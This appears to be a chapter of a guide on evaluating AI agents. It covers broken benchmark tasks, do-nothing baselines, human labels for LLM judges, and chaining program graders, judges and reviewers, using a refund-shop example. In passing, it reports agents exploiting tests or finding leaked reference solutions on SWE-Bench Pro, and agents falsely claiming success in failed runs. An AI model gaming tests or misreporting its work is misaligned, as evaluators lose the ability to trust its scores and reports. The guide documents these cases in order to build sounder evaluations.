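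An agent can also score zero because it runs out of time. On the repaired Terminal-Bench, more than half of failed runs timed out. Buchanan and colleagues gave some of the agents up to 32 times the original limit, and many more tasks became solvable. For GPT-5.4, the longer limit closed a gap of about 20 points between two scaffolds. Some tasks remained unsolved even then, although their reference solutions passed, so they were probably too hard for the agents tested.

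A good way to check whether a task can be solved is to have a person try it with the agent's tools. *τ-Emotion-Bench* did this for some of the tasks that every model had failed in every run, and the person completed them.

Agents sometimes pass broken tasks. Five of the tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired had pass rates between zero and 15%, which rose above 50% once the tests accepted valid solutions. Passes can also be suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the model's reasoning referred to a later software release that contained the parameter the hidden tests required, so it had probably seen the answer in training.

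### One refund task, from draft to use

The kettle task shows how these tests work together. In the shop's first draft of the task, the customer asks for a $54 refund. The kettle arrived 45 days ago, but its heating base came in a separate parcel 28 days ago. The grader passes a run if the database is unchanged at the end.

1. Two employees read the task. One refuses the refund because the kettle is more than 30 days old. The other grants it because the customer had no working kettle until the base arrived. The policy doesn't settle the question, so the shop changes the order to a single parcel.
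2. An employee works through the reference solution: verify the customer, look up the order, refuse, and explain the 30-day limit. The grader fails it, because the identity check adds a record to the database. The shop tells the grader to ignore that record.
3. The do-nothing agent passes, so the shop adds program checks for the identity record and the order lookup, and a judge for the reason given. An agent that lists every reason in the policy still passes, until the shop changes the rubric to reject false reasons. The reference solution then has to pass the new graders.
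4. The shop runs the task twice. The order table resets but the support notes don't, and on the second run the agent finds its own earlier note that the refund was refused. The shop resets the notes as well.
5. The order lookup returns a column called test_case, which contains the words "refuse, 45 days". The shop removes it.
6. In a pilot five weeks later, the agent passes this task in 18 of 20 runs but fails the companion task, with the 12-day-old kettle, in all 20.

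The trajectories show why the score was zero. The delivery dates in the database were fixed, but the harness used the real date, so the kettle delivered 12 days earlier now counted as delivered 47 days earlier. The agent was right to refuse every time. The shop freezes the harness's clock at the date it wrote the tasks. Princeton found a similar problem in τ-bench, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* excludes tasks whose requested actions were impossible because their dates had passed.

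An agent that looks up every order and then always refuses, saying it is too late, will still pass, and no change to this task can prevent that. The shop therefore reports the two kettle tasks as a pair, which the agent passes only if it gets both right. An agent that always refuses now fails every pair, and one that guesses whether to refuse but otherwise does everything correctly passes a quarter of the pairs instead of half the tasks.

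### Reading a score between a floor and a ceiling

A score of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless agent and a perfect one would get. Suppose the shop had skipped these tests, and 60 of its 200 tasks were refusals that checked only the database. A do-nothing agent would pass those 60, so the *floor* would be 30%. If the reference solutions passed only 190 tasks, the *ceiling* would be 95%. An agent that scores 75% has then covered this much of the available range:

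(75 − 30) / (95 − 30) = 69%

This calculation assumes that a working agent passes every task a do-nothing agent passes, which isn't always true. GPT-4o scored below the floor on τ-bench's airline tasks. Two refund agents could each pass 150 tasks, the first by passing all 60 refusals and 90 of the 140 other tasks, and the second by passing 40 refusals and 110 other tasks. Their adjusted scores would be the same, but the second agent may be paying out refunds it should refuse. The shop should report results for refusals and other tasks separately or, better still, also repair the graders so that the floor is close to zero.

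A simple comparison agent gives a more demanding baseline. The shop could write a short program, without a language model, that looks up the order, checks its age and price, and issues or refuses the refund. If that program passes 120 tasks and the agent passes 150, the shop gets roughly 30 more passed tasks for the cost of the model.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark can fall after release. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, includes 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, and Zhu and colleagues found that changes to real websites had broken 13 of them. If no agent can pass those 13, the highest possible score on the Chrome tasks is 72%. They estimated that the broken tasks caused OSWorld to understate one leading agent's performance on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

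Human results are also a useful comparison, but they depend on who did the tasks and under what conditions. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the task writers objects that people could give up when stuck, that most attempts stopped at eight hours, and that the average included only successful attempts. These conditions probably make the longest tasks look quicker than they would be for a typical expert.

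People's results aren't an upper limit either. Zhong and colleagues first reproduced the best published result for each of 20 scientific benchmarks to confirm the baseline, and at least one agent then beat it on every benchmark. If the shop's employees pass 46 of 50 refund tasks with the agent's tools, a careful agent could still pass more. If several employees fail the same four tasks, the shop should recheck those tasks.

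When evaluators can't repair every fault, they can estimate how much the faults affect the results. Zhu and colleagues did this for BIRD, a benchmark of database queries with known errors in its answers. The leading system scored 74.9%. After they accounted for the errors, its likely score was between 66.8% and 71.4%, and its true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 13th.

### Audits and repaired benchmarks in 2026

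OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro, and five engineers reviewed each task that an automatic filter had flagged. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. The best models had already reached 80.3%. If that estimate is right, at least ten points of that score come from broken tasks. Models can pass broken tasks because some faults make a task easier, such as tests that accept an incomplete fix.

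Agents also passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks by finding accessible reference solutions. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to review 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. On the 36 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that both Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 exploited the test on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4. The review looks fairly reliable, since it matched two human reviewers on all 31 sampled runs where the two humans agreed. But the models ran under different configurations, which may explain some of the drop.

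Luo and colleagues also found that blocking the route an agent had used to get an answer could leave another route to the same answer open. After a repair, they check that the reference solution still passes, then have fresh agents attempt the task and review any new passes.

Terminal-Bench has fared better, although Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. People had reviewed the tasks and tested them for exploits before release. In 57% of the faulty tasks the instruction and the tests did not match, and in 43% something outside the task had changed, such as a software package. Terminal-Bench (2026) announced the repaired version, 2.1, in May. Between the two versions, the scores of 19 agents moved by up to 12 points, but their ranks moved by no more than three places. The old version therefore still ranked agents fairly well, though its scores were a poor measure of how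 good they were. The two weakest agents scored lower after the repairs, perhaps because most of the repaired tasks were hard tasks they rarely solved anyway.

Yao and colleagues' τ-bench is now τ³-bench, which includes corrections from several outside audits. Sierra's *tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks, including the banking tasks from τ-knowledge, which also needed repairs. *SENTINEL* (2026) compared 2,572 failed runs with their references and found tasks that no correct agent could pass, in some cases because the reference depended on a choice that the policy and the customer's instructions left open. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, repaired 6 of 50 airline tasks and 12 of 114 retail tasks. A τ-bench score therefore means little unless it is reported with the benchmark version.

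METR (2026) also changed its suite, removing 15 of its 170 tasks, updating 53 and adding 73. The resulting version, Time Horizon 1.1, is still current. CORE-Bench's developers declared it solved in December 2025 and planned to move on to a set of papers they had held back.

Language models make these audits less work, but people still have to check the results. Buchanan and colleagues' automated audit flagged 14 of 34 tasks from another collection, Harbor-Index, and people confirmed 12 of those 14. It also missed several faults, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible correct answers. Rerunning the reference solutions takes even less work, and the shop could do it every night to catch outside changes that stop a solution from passing.

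Every repair also makes older scores harder to compare with new ones. If the shop corrects 20 of its 200 tasks, last month's 140 passes are no longer a baseline for this month's agent. The shop has to run last month's agent again on the corrected tasks. If only the graders changed, it can regrade the saved runs instead.

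## Human labels as the standard for a judge

A reference solution can show that a program grader works, but it can't show whether a judge is right that a customer agreed to a refund. To test the judge, the shop has to compare its verdicts with human labels for the same runs. If those labels are wrong, the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity will be wrong too, and adjusting the judge to fit the labels will make it repeat the same mistakes.

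### Reliability and validity

Labels are *reliable* if different people give the same run the same label, and *valid* if they measure what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose two employees count the shop's 30-day refund window from the order date instead of the delivery date. They could agree on every run, with a kappa of 1, but both would wrongly fail an agent that refunded a kettle 33 days after it was ordered and 28 days after it was delivered.

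Reliability is much easier to measure than validity, because it takes only a second set of labels. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that people wrongly assume reliable ratings are valid. It adds that researchers can often only argue that their labellers and rules should produce valid ratings. Early studies of judges mostly relied on correlation with human judgements, but *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that those judgements might not have been valid themselves.

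Unreliable labels do limit how good a judge can appear. If the scores of two single labellers correlate at R₁, the average score of k labellers has a reliability of

R_k = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

and even a perfect judge should correlate with that average at no more than about √R_k. Three labellers whose scores correlate at 0.56 have a joint reliability of 0.79, which gives a ceiling of 0.89. Five labellers at 0.49 reach 0.83 and a ceiling of 0.91. By this measure, both panels look like sound standards for a judge.

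### One judge and two panels

Those figures describe two real panels that rated the coherence of the same 1,600 summaries. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with both panels. The summaries come from SummEval, a dataset in which 16 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. A panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, as did the judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters.

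The judge's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality rated, but with the crowdworkers' average at only 0.03 to 0.07. One crowdworker's scores correlated with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63, so random noise doesn't explain the gap. A weak judge doesn't explain it either, because the experts' average correlated with the crowdworkers' scores at only 0.01 to 0.07. When Narayanan replaced a small model with one 64 times larger, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never got above about 0.05.

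The crowdworkers' scores varied consistently with the article being summarized, but not with the system that wrote the summary. The system explained only about 1% of the variation in their scores, which is what chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores. The article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, compared with 6% expected by chance. Their labels therefore can't rank the 16 systems, however reliable they are.

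This result comes from one dataset of summaries and one family of judges, with no agents. The panels also followed different procedures, since the experts scored a second time after seeing each other's first scores. So the result doesn't show that crowdworkers label badly or that the experts were right. But it does mean that a claim that a judge "agrees with people" means almost nothing unless the evaluator says which people and how they labelled.

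In the refund suite, the equivalent would be labellers who mark down every refusal because the customer leaves unhappy. Their labels would be consistent, but would depend almost entirely on the task rather than on how the agent handled it. The shop can check for this by mixing in runs from a deliberately bad agent, such as one that can't read the policy. If both agents get similar labels, the labels are useless for comparing versions. If the labels differ, the labellers may still be reacting to something irrelevant, such as longer messages.

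In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that read only the surface form of two answers, such as their length. These predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, where guessing would match about half. A judge could therefore score moderately well on such labels by relying on surface form.

Chen and colleagues instead test judges with pairs of small edits, and the shop could test its labellers the same way. Deleting the customer's "yes" from a good run should change the label to a fail, while rewording the agent's greeting should leave the label unchanged. In tests on scientific claims, seven judges kept their verdict after about 95% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it after only 32% of the edits that should have.

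### Labels before and after seeing the judge's verdict

People also miss things in long trajectories, and a judge can point them out. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) measured how this affects human labellers. The labellers reviewed 106 runs in which a small agent, Fara-7B, attempted tasks on websites. After practice on 10 runs with known answers, two people labelled each run blind, using the task, the trajectory and an unscored rubric. They then saw the verdict and rubric scores of a judge called the Universal Verifier, and said whether they agreed.

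The labellers changed 34 of their verdicts on the outcome, or 16.6%. In 31 of those cases they changed a success to a failure.

| | Blind | After seeing the judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between the judge and people | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Labelled successes that the judge failed | 62% | 35% |
| Labelled failures that the judge passed | 5% | 4% |
| Agreement between two labellers | 79.6% | 82.5% |
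| Kappa between two labellers | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Together with the judge's overall accuracy, these error rates imply that people passed about 28% of the runs when blind and about 16% afterwards, so the agent's measured success rate nearly halved though the agent had not changed. This also explains why agreement between labellers rose while their kappa fell, because two people who fail most runs agree more often by chance, and kappa discounts chance agreement.

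One reading is that the judge caught failures that people had missed. A labeller's account supports this with checkable details. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters, so the labeller trusted the result, but a cheaper car was visible on the page. In another, the agent found the list of maps the user wanted but never gave it to them. The labeller had also credited an agent with finding services at a UPS location because they sounded normal, although no screenshot showed them.

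The judge may instead have swayed the labellers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers tag the themes in quotes from community conversations, some with a model's suggested tags in view. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision with the share of correct tags found. Both models scored higher against labels they had influenced. GPT-4's tags scored 0.47 against labels from unaided people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen those tags. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

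AI suggestions can bias people's answers to factual questions, such as whether a cheaper car is on the page, though probably less than their answers to subjective ones, such as which themes to choose. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI-suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. People accepted more wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, and those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Bonus payments for accuracy made no consistent difference.

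The changes from failure to success are weak evidence for the first reading, because labellers who simply deferred to the judge would have made few of them. By the published rates, the judge passed only about 4 runs that people had failed and failed about 18 that people had passed, so pure deference would have produced mostly changes to failure.

The experiment had no comparison group that could have separated the two readings, such as one that took a second look without the judge's verdict or one that saw arguments for a wrong verdict. The labeller's examples make it likely that many of the changes were real corrections, but nobody knows how many.

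This matters for the paper's main claim, that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. On these 106 runs, the claim depends on labels people gave after seeing the judge's verdict. The judge's kappa with those labels was 0.58, averaged over three runs of the judge. With blind labels, the judge's kappa was 0.39, while the labellers' kappa with each other was 0.57. The judge reached 0.64 on a separate set of 140 runs labelled by in-house experts, but its developer had used that set to improve the judge.

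Labels made after people see a judge's assessment can also distort comparisons between judges, because they inflate agreement for judges that resemble the one people saw (*Poli-Bias*, 2026). In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), people reviewed their disagreements with the judge after reading its reasons, but the paper uses that round only to study the disputed cases, not to measure agreement. The shop should likewise keep the blind labels unchanged, record any corrections separately and report the judge's results on both.

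### Errors in experts' labels

Blind labels by experts can also be wrong. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 web-agent runs labeled by six people who research such agents. Each run had one expert reviewer, except for one agent's runs on one benchmark, which had two. On those runs, the two sets of labels agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

A reviewer working with Rosset and colleagues later rechecked 30 runs that the experts had marked successful and rejected 8. In one rejected run, the agent was supposed to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot.

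With only 30 runs, the true share of doubtful successes could be about 14% to 44%. A single reviewer applied a different team's guidelines, so some of the 8 may be differences in definition rather than mistakes. Because the sample contained only successes, it can't show how many good runs the experts had marked as failures. Still, the phone screenshot is a clear error, and the 89.3% agreement between labellers gave little indication of a problem this large.

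When reviewers mistakenly pass failed runs, their labels favour lenient judges. Suppose the shop's reviewers pass 50 of 100 refund runs, but 10 of those 50 actually failed because the agent never got the customer's consent. A perfect judge passes only the other 40, so its measured sensitivity is 80%. A judge that overlooks consent exactly as the reviewers did scores 100% on both sensitivity and specificity, so the shop would choose it over the perfect judge.

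### One responsible expert or a panel

hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by two teachers of a course on evaluation, recommends that most small and medium-sized companies give one expert the final say on quality. For a support agent this might be the head of customer service. One person applies one standard, doesn't have to negotiate every label, and knows things about customers that no rubric contains. The guide is wary of outside labellers for the same reason. It adds that a product which seems to need five experts to judge one conversation may be trying to do too much.

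The drawback of relying on one expert is that nobody notices the expert's mistakes. A panel catches many of them. If three people each label 90% of runs correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had three people independently label each run of computer-using agents. They kept unanimous labels, but when the three disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and decided the label instead of using the majority vote.

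Human labelling is slow. Labelling 1,019 finished runs took about 800 hours, an average of 47 minutes each, although some runs had 100 steps and the total includes rechecking the hardest ones. Labelling every step as well would take longer.

The better arrangement depends on the kind of mistake people make. A panel corrects random slips but not a misunderstanding that all its members share, as with the employees who count from the order date. Correcting that takes someone with authority over the policy. The shop sets its own refund policy, so one person there should own the standard, and a second person should label some of the same runs to catch slips. A public benchmark has no such owner, so it needs a panel more.

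### A labelling procedure

Suppose the shop wants to test a judge that decides whether the customer explicitly agreed to the refund. The head of customer service will be responsible for the labels.

The labeller should see, on one screen, the conversation, the order, the policy, the date in the test, and the database before and after the run. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* gives similar advice, because experts often need context that isn't in the conversation. The screen should hide the judge's verdict and the agent's version.

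The owner reads about 30 runs before settling the details of the rubric, because people discover some of their criteria only by looking at examples. hamel.dev also advises against letting an AI system suggest problems during this first reading, since its guesses can bias the reader. If the rubric changes later, the owner has to relabel the affected runs.

The owner gives each run a pass or a fail, with a written reason. On a scale of 1 to 5, people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and they tend to choose the middle to avoid a decision. Rosset and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked labellers to judge how well the agent had carried out its task, both as a yes or no and as a score from 0 to 1. Two people's scores differed by 0.21 on average. When the researchers counted scores of 0.8 or more as passes, the kappa between labellers was 0.36, compared with 0.45 for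 the direct yes or no.

A pass still needs a definition. In one of hamel.dev's examples, an agent cancels a flight without asking the customer to confirm, and the expert passes the agent because it did what the customer wanted. Under the shop's policy, the same behaviour fails.

When instructions allow more than one reasonable verdict on a run, forcing people to choose one captures less information than letting them mark every verdict they would accept, according to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). The shop can add an "either verdict is defensible" option and treat each use of it as a sign that the rubric needs another rule.

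The sample needs enough failures to measure the judge's specificity. If the agent gets consent in 95% of runs, a random sample of 200 contains about 10 failures, and a single verdict on one of them changes the measured specificity by about 10 percentage points. The shop should add failures from older versions of the agent until about half the sample is failures. Sun and colleagues used agents of varying ability and got 57% failures. An old agent's failures may be easier to spot than the current one's, so the sample should include as many recent failures as the shop can find. A balanced sample does not measure how often the agent succeeds.

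*Blind double labelling.* A second employee labels 60 of the 200 runs without seeing the owner's labels. *Harness-Bench* (2026) did this for 100 agent runs and also hid a model's labels. Its two labellers chose exactly the same set of errors in 97% of runs. In the shop, the owner and the employee each pass 30 of the 60 runs and agree on 54, which gives a kappa of 0.8.

In three of the six disputed runs, the customer wrote "whatever, just fix it". The second employee counted this as consent, but the owner didn't. The owner adds a rule that consent must refer to the refund. In the other three, the customer had agreed before the agent stated the amount, and the owner had missed it. The owner corrects those labels and searches the remaining 140 runs for both patterns. The shop also keeps the original labels, because agreement reached after a discussion doesn't measure reliability.

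Sun and colleagues discarded runs that still had quality problems instead of forcing a label on them. That makes the standard cleaner, but dropping every difficult run would make a judge look more accurate than it is. They also built a harder subset, mostly from runs their labellers had disagreed on, and judges averaged only 52% accuracy on it. The shop should keep its disputed runs and report the judge's results on them separately.

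hamel.dev suggests using 10% to 20% of the labels as examples in the judge's prompt, using 40% to 45% to improve the judge, and holding out the rest for one final test. For the shop, that could be 20, 90 and 90 runs. All runs of the same task should go into the same part, or the final test will contain conversations much like those used to tune the judge.

The guide recommends 100 to 200 labels for each kind of failure, with at least 30 passes and 30 fails in each of the two larger parts. Each of those parts gets 45% of the labels, so 100 labels are too few and the minimum is about 134. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for comparing a judge with a panel, recommends at least 100 items, because judges that passed its test with 300 usually passed with about 100. Estimating the judge's error rates precisely can take many more labels.

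## When a program can grade and when a judge is needed

Labelling runs and tuning a judge take a lot of work, so the shop should know which of its checks need a judge. Anthropic gives the usual rule, which is to choose programs where possible, language models where necessary or where a check needs more flexibility, and people sparingly, as extra validation. The rule depends on programs being cheap to run, repeatable and right about what they check, and on judges accepting valid work that the test's author didn't foresee.

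A program costs little to run, but someone has to write it. One database comparison can grade all 200 refund tasks, because only the expected rows differ. Phone apps are harder because a program that checks a phone's state must be engineered separately for each task, as Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. Tests on live websites also go out of date. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from an older web benchmark and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference routes.

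A grading program gives the same answer the same grade every time, even when that grade is wrong. If it rejects "$54.00" because it accepts only "$54", running the suite again won't reveal the problem.

### Programs and judges on the same runs

AgentRewardBench, which Lù and colleagues published in April 2025, compares grading programs and automated judges with expert labels. Agents using four models attempted 351 tasks from five benchmarks, producing 1,302 runs. WebArena and VisualWebArena use copies of shops, forums and other websites, AssistantBench sends agents to the real web, and WorkArena and WorkArena++ use business software. The experts recorded whether each run succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck in a loop. Twelve judges then graded the runs, using different models and different evidence, such as a screenshot of the final page or a text version of it.

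When the benchmarks' own program graders passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time (precision). But the programs passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful (sensitivity, which the paper calls recall). The judges were instead too lenient. Most of them passed about 80% of the successful runs, but none reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures according to the experts.

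One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent gave the correct park in a full sentence, and the grading program failed the answer because it didn't exactly match "Acadia National Park". A judge would have accepted it. But in another task, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent put it in the cart and stopped. A judge using GPT-4o passed the run and stated that the agent had bought the cereal. A program that checked for an order would have failed the run.

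These errors changed the ranking of the agents as well as their scores. The table gives each agent's success rate on the WebArena tasks.

| Agent's model | Experts | Programs | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but both the programs and the judge put Qwen2.5-VL ahead.

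The 55.9% figure may understate the programs' sensitivity. A reviewer later rechecked 30 runs that these experts had passed and rejected 8. If the experts wrongly passed the same share of all the runs they counted as successes, and the programs failed every one of those bad runs, the programs' true sensitivity would be about 76%. Even in this most favourable case, they would miss about a quarter of the good runs.

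Their precision also ranged from 100% on WorkArena to 25% on AssistantBench. AssistantBench gives credit for words an answer shares with the reference, which is a weak sign that the answer is right. The 25% is a rough figure because AssistantBench has only 33 tasks, but it's still a good reason not to assume that a program grades accurately.

### Newer judges are stricter

The models in AgentRewardBench are now old, and later judges make different mistakes. Xue and colleagues' WebJudge lists a task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and gives a verdict. With OpenAI's o4-mini, it reached 82.0% precision on AgentRewardBench. But it put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on WebArena at 33.3%, much closer to the programs' figure than to the experts'.

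In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested current models in November on 292 of the AgentRewardBench runs, 92 of which had succeeded. GPT-5.6 with reasoning had a precision of 81.1% and a sensitivity of 65.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 had a precision of 89.3% and a sensitivity of 54.3%. It passed 56 runs, 50 of them correctly, and missed the other 42 successes. These results are close to those of the 2025 program graders, so a team that replaced its program with this judge to stop rejecting valid work would probably be disappointed.

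The judges may have been this strict partly because they saw no screenshots, only the agent's actions, its shortened reasoning and the text of the final page. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested two judges, with and without screenshots, on finding runs that program graders had wrongly failed. Without screenshots, one judge found 8 of these runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. However, the Universal Verifier uses screenshots and still failed most of the runs that people had passed blind.

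A judge's strictness also depends partly on the threshold for a pass. The judges returned a probability of success, and Subramanian counted anything above 50% as a pass. Given one successful and one failed run, Opus 5.5 gave the successful run the higher probability about 93% of the time, the best result of any model tested. With a lower threshold, it would pass more of the successful runs but also more of the failed ones.

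All the judges were poor at detecting side effects. None scored above 36% on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, though the exact scores are uncertain because only 19 runs had side effects. Comparing the whole database would catch an agent that cancelled the wrong order, so the shop has no reason to ask a judge about it.

### Wrong rejections in OSWorld-Verified

Programs do better when they read the state of a system directly. Wang, Gu and colleagues had people label 205 runs from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks whose graders check the phone's state. Those graders had a precision of 98.6% and a sensitivity of 87.2%. A judge using GPT-5-mini had a precision of 86.9% and a sensitivity of 93.6%.

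*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) audited the grading scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld computer-use benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had attempted 361 tasks, and the scripts passed 55.9% of the runs, or about 202. People read every passed run and found no false passes. Two annotators then read the roughly 159 rejected runs. One found 37 successes and the other found 35, with 34 in common. Cui and colleagues counted only those 34 as successes and otherwise kept the scripts' verdicts. This raises the agent's success rate from 56% to about 65% and means the scripts passed about 86% of the successful runs (their sensitivity).

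In one of the wrongly failed runs, the agent had to change Chrome's language to Korean. It used typed commands instead of the settings menu, but the script accepted only the menu route. In another, the agent had to rename a photo after the mountain it showed. The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", but the agent wrote "Mount Huashan.jpg". A third case is more debatable. The agent had to add a column to a table that filled columns A and B. It put the new column in D, but the script checked only column C.

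The annotators saw only rejected runs, so they knew the script's verdict before they gave their own. Cui and colleagues also had an interest in finding wrong rejections, because they were testing their own judge, and its measured precision rose from 79.2% to 94.0% when the human labels replaced the scripts' verdicts. The Korean and mountain examples are still convincing, and the annotators rarely disagreed. The lack of false passes in 202 runs is also good evidence, although the true rate could still be up to about 1.5%.

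*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* found fewer wrong rejections. In a sample of failed runs from five benchmarks, 10.7% were grader errors and another 4.7% came from broken tasks. WebArena had the highest share of grader errors (5 of 23), and its program again rejected acceptable answers because of their wording.

### A program first, then a judge, then a person

If a program almost never passes a bad run but rejects some good ones, evaluators can accept its passes and send only its rejections to a judge. When the judge disagrees with a rejection, a person decides whether the run passes.

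Suppose the program has sensitivity s and specificity t, and the judge has sensitivity j and specificity k on the runs that the program rejected. A good run passes if the program passes it, or if the program rejects it and the judge passes it. A bad run fails only if both reject it. Before any person gets involved, the combination therefore has

sensitivity = s + (1 − s) × j and specificity = t × k

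The combination always passes at least as many good runs as the program alone, but also at least as many bad ones. In an example with 200 refund runs, 120 truly succeeded. The program passes 100 of the good runs and none of the bad ones. The judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the person is always right.

| Grading method | Good runs passed (of 120) | Bad runs passed (of 80) | Wrong verdicts | Reported success rate |
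|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 100 | 0 | 20 | 50% |
| Judge alone | 108 | 8 | 20 | 58% |
| Program, then judge | 118 | 8 | 10 | 63% |
| Program, judge, then person | 118 | 0 | 2 | 59% |

The true success rate is 60%. The judge alone gives a rate close to this, but only because it wrongly passes nearly as many runs as it wrongly fails. With all three graders, the person reads 26 runs instead of 200, and the remaining errors are two good runs that both the program and the judge rejected.

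The AndroidWorld results show why the person is needed. The percentages correspond to 78 successes. The program missed 10 of them and wrongly passed one other run, for a total of 11 errors. The GPT-5-mini judge missed 5 successes and wrongly passed 11 runs. If a pass from either grader counted as a success, there would be 11 or 12 false passes and up to 5 misses, depending on how far the errors overlapped. That makes 11 to 17 errors, so adding this judge could not have improved on the program alone. If a reliable person had also checked the 15 to 21 runs that the program rejected and the judge passed, there would have been at most 6 errors.

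A stricter judge might work without human review. GPT-5.2 wrongly passed only 4 of the AndroidWorld runs but missed 19 successes, and combining it with the program would give between 4 and 15 errors. Wang, Gu and colleagues also adjusted strictness by having six judging methods vote, all using GPT-5-mini. Across their full set of 931 runs, requiring three votes for a pass gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% sensitivity. Requiring five raised precision to 95.1% but lowered sensitivity to 67.4%. The shop can use the lenient setting if a person reviews every overturned rejection, and should use the strict one if nobody does.

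The judge's decisions to overturn rejections become less reliable as the grading program improves. In the refund example, 20 of the 100 rejected runs were good, and the judge overturned 26 rejections, 18 of them correctly. If the shop fixed the program so that only 2 of 100 rejected runs were good, the same judge would correctly overturn about 2 rejections and wrongly overturn about 10. The shop could then reasonably drop the judge and have a person read a sample of rejections.

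A reviewer needs rules for overturning a program's rejection. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) has reviewers read every run that the program failed. They may change the verdict only if the run demonstrably met the requirements and the program rejected it for a documented reason, such as the format of an answer. Incomplete answers and actions that the agent intended but never carried out remain failures. Reviewers look for evidence first in the state of the environment, then in screenshots, the results of the agent's actions, its final answer, and last its own notes, which can never override the observed state.

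The judge should review the evidence in the same order, because many rejected runs end with the kind of false claim of success that Advani counted. A judge that reads only the conversation might accept the claim and overturn a correct rejection, so it should also check the refund table. Cui and colleagues' judge can inspect the computer's files and settings after the run, and it reached 94.0% precision and 95.2% sensitivity on the relabelled OSWorld-Verified runs. Another judge used the same model to read the actions and the last 15 screenshots, and it reached 87.7% precision and 89.5% sensitivity.

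Each confirmed overturn should lead to a repair to the test. When the person accepts "Mount Huashan.jpg", the test's owner adds the name to the accepted list and regrades all saved runs, so the next agent that gives the same answer can pass without a judge.

### When this method fails

The method fails if an agent can pass the program's check without doing the task, because the judge and the person see only rejections and nobody catches the wrong pass. A judge that reviews only rejections would not have caught the do-nothing agent that passed the first draft of the 45-day kettle task. Most of the program graders in AgentRewardBench would be unsuitable as a first stage because about one in six of their passes was wrong. The shop should test the program with bad agents first, as it did with the kettle tasks, and keep reading a random sample of passes afterwards.

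Grading by program also fails if the program checks only part of what the task requires. Even if the refund row is correct, a judge still has to check that the customer consented, and the run succeeds only if both checks pass. A judge should overturn the program's result only on the criterion the program checked, for instance when the program expects a card refund but the customer chose store credit. If the agent refunded the wrong amount, the run still fails even if the agent was polite.

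Reviewing only rejections can raise a score but can't lower it. If the shop does this for its new agent but compares the result with last month's unreviewed score, the new agent will look better even if nothing has changed. Both agents need the same review, and the shop should keep the original program scores next to the corrected ones.

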